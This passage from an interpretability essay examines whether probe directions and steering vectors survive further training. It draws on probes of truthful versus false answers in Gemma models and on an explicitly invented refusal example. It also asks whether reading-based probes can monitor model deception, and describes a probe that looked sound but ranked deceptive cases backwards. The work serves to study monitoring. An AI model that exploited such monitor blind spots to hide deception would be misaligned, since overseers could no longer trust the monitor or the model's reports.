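The RL-trained Gemma was already at the floor for truthful answers, so only an increase could have shown up. The instructed Gemma had no such floor overall, but small pushes still had no effect. Larger pushes had some effect at layer 32 and fully controlled the answer at layer 24. Someone who stopped at a push of 0.09, or tested only layer 40, would have concluded that the direction did not influence the answer.

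This control doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent the truth. The push was the same on every trial, so it may simply have favoured the answer "1", which is truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. At layer 24, the two rates did move in exactly opposite ways.

In the RL-trained Gemma, steering at layer 32 still had no effect with much larger pushes, so weak pushes are unlikely to explain the result there. Ablation also left behaviour unchanged, but this does not show whether the model needed the information, because the ablation failed to remove it. After Jayabahu ablated the probe's direction, a refitted probe still read the bit perfectly. Even with eight directions removed, a refitted probe reached an AUROC of 0.61, compared with about 0.58 for probes trained on shuffled labels. In comparable models, replacing the whole hidden state with the state from the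 matching ally prompt flipped nearly every answer, so the hidden state contains something that determines the answer.

Each of these directions came from the same checkpoint it was tested on, so later training can't explain the null results. If a direction had come from an earlier checkpoint, the same result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the mechanism was gone.

### The smallest experiment that separates the explanations

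To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs to test every direction in every checkpoint. With an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B, the procedure would be:

1. Choose texts in which the concept doesn't coincide with particular words or with the expected answer. Choose prompts on which both checkpoints show the behaviour at an intermediate rate.
2. Compute a mean-difference direction in each checkpoint, at the same few layers. Keep separate texts for testing.
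3. Use both directions as frozen probes in both checkpoints, and refit a probe in each.
4. Add both directions in both checkpoints, with both signs and at several strengths. Compare their effects at an equal side effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker do.
5. Ablate both directions in both checkpoints, and refit a probe afterwards to see how much of the concept remains readable.
6. Repeat the steering tests with random directions.

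A direction with no special effect would still beat all 19 random directions one time in 20. Each direction gets seven interventions: three strengths in each of two signs, plus one ablation. Testing 21 directions in two checkpoints therefore takes 294 steered runs per layer, plus the two unsteered ones. Sadeghi and Becker point out that interventions with equal side effects on neutral text may not disrupt the task equally, so the experimenter should also check that the steered answers remain coherent.

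Testing B's direction in A helps locate the change. If B's direction steers A well, A's later layers could respond to it before the additional training. If it steers only B, that response is probably new.

Jayabahu's study shows why the choice of training texts for a probe matters. When a probe was trained only on allies, the true bit always matched the required answer. That probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals in the RL-trained Gemma, although the information was still there. Refitting a probe at each checkpoint would repeat this mistake if the training texts had the same flaw. In another test, which changed the prompt but not the model's weights, a frozen probe and a refitted probe both classified every ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, however, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080.

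### An invented example

Suppose checkpoint B is checkpoint A after RL, the concept is harmfulness, and the behaviour is refusal. Without steering, both checkpoints refuse 50% of a set of borderline requests. In the invented numbers below, "old" is the direction from A, "new" is the direction from B, and changes in refusals are in percentage points.

| Test | A: old | A: new | B: old | B: new | B: strongest of 19 random directions |
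|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC as a probe | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Refusals after addition | +40 | +9 | +4 | +42 | +5 |
| Refusals after ablation | −30 | −5 | −3 | −28 | −4 |
| AUROC of a refitted probe after ablation | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Reading retention is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. Writing retention is 4/42, or 10%, when measured by addition and 3/28, or 11%, when measured by ablation. The old direction's effects in B are no larger than those of the strongest random direction, so only reading survives in this case.

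The new direction raises refusals in B by 42 points, so the layer and prompts are suitable and the refusal rate has room to rise. The old direction raises refusals in A by 40 points, so it was originally a good steering vector. Suppose also that the old direction never raised refusals in B by more than 5 points, at any strength within the side-effect limit or at any other layer tested. Then insufficient steering strength or a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the failure.

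Ablating the old direction in B changes refusals only slightly, but this doesn't prove that B makes no use of that direction. A refitted probe still has an AUROC of 0.85 after the ablation, so other directions carry redundant information that B could use instead. Ablating the new direction removes nearly all the readable information and lowers refusals by 28 points, so the unsteered refusals depend on that direction.

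If the noise is equal in every direction and the later layers respond most strongly along the concept direction, the mismatch is evidence that training changed the later layers' response relative to the representation, rather than rotating the whole computation. Under these assumptions, the cosine rule applies to steering as well as reading, so a rotation would reduce both by the same factor. The AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95 convert to d′ values of 1.81 and 2.33, so the old probe keeps 78% of the separation. After a rotation, the old vector should also keep about 78% of its steering effect, but it keeps only 10%. The weak effect of the new direction in A also suggests that the later layers' response changed.

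B still represents harmfulness partly along the old direction, so the old probe is still usable. But B's refusals now depend on a direction to which A's later layers responded only weakly, so the old steering vector no longer works. The refusal mechanism has changed from this layer onwards, although parts of it, such as individual attention heads, may remain.

The conclusion would be different if the new direction had raised refusals by only 5 points in B. Writing retention would then be 4/5, or 80%, but both effects would be no larger than that of a random direction. The experiment would have found no way to steer refusals in B, so the old vector's failure would not be evidence for or against persistence.

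### Is reading enough for monitoring?

Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests may not care how the model produces its refusals. This is close to what Joshi and colleagues call the pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues. On that view, researchers should judge a method by how well it does on tasks chosen to represent the final goal. For a monitor, the relevant evidence is how many harmful requests it catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate, on texts like those it will screen, and a steering test adds little to that evidence.

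Choosing a truth monitor by its steering effect could even lead to a worse monitor. In Jayabahu's instructed Gemma, the direction from the probe trained only on allies had a much larger steering effect at layer 32 than the direction from the probe trained on both allies and rivals. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with the allies-only direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37–52% for the other direction. But the allies-only direction ranked the rival trials backwards.

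Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it depends on something that also holds outside the test. This is a serious problem when nobody has examples of the case that matters most, such as a model's undetected deception. The probe trained only on allies passed the checks available to someone without deceptive examples but failed on rivals. However, the remedy in that experiment was better training data rather than a steering test.

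Claims about mechanism do need evidence from interventions, but a single successful intervention isn't enough. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering vector as a control handle. It shows that pushing activations in a direction can produce a behaviour, not that the behaviour normally needs that direction or that nothing else can produce it. Ablation comes closer to testing this, because the experimenter can rerun the same prompt without the direction. The result still depends on what else the experimenter holds fixed, such as whether later layers are allowed to restore the missing component.

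A reading test is therefore enough for a monitor that its operators can keep checking on relevant, labelled cases. It isn't enough to show that the model still works in the same way, or to justify trusting the monitor in situations that nobody can check. Evidence about the mechanism may help in those situations, but only if the same mechanism operates in them.

### From one pair of checkpoints to a later model

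A result from A and B may not hold for a later checkpoint C. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a question of transportability, meaning what must stay the same for a causal finding to hold in a new setting. The old probe would depend on C's hidden states and the old vector on C's later layers, and tests on A and B don't cover either.

A single well-controlled case in which the probe survives but the mechanism changes is enough to show that probe survival doesn't guarantee persistence. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. If a probe survives one update, its failure rate could still be as high as 95% per update, at the 95% confidence level. After ten survivals in a row, the upper limit is still 26%, assuming the updates are independent and similar to one another.

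Updates may differ even when they start from the same model. In Du and colleagues' experiments, adding the base Llama's refusal direction still caused most refusals in one descendant but very few in another. A stronger model may also come from much longer training, different data or a new architecture. If its developers pretrained it from a new random start, copying the vector is not a meaningful test.

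If C continues the same lineage, the results from A and B can still help a developer decide what to test. In the invented example, the developer could recheck the old probe on C with fresh labelled requests before continuing to use it as a monitor. For steering, it would make more sense to start from B's direction and compute C's native direction as a baseline.
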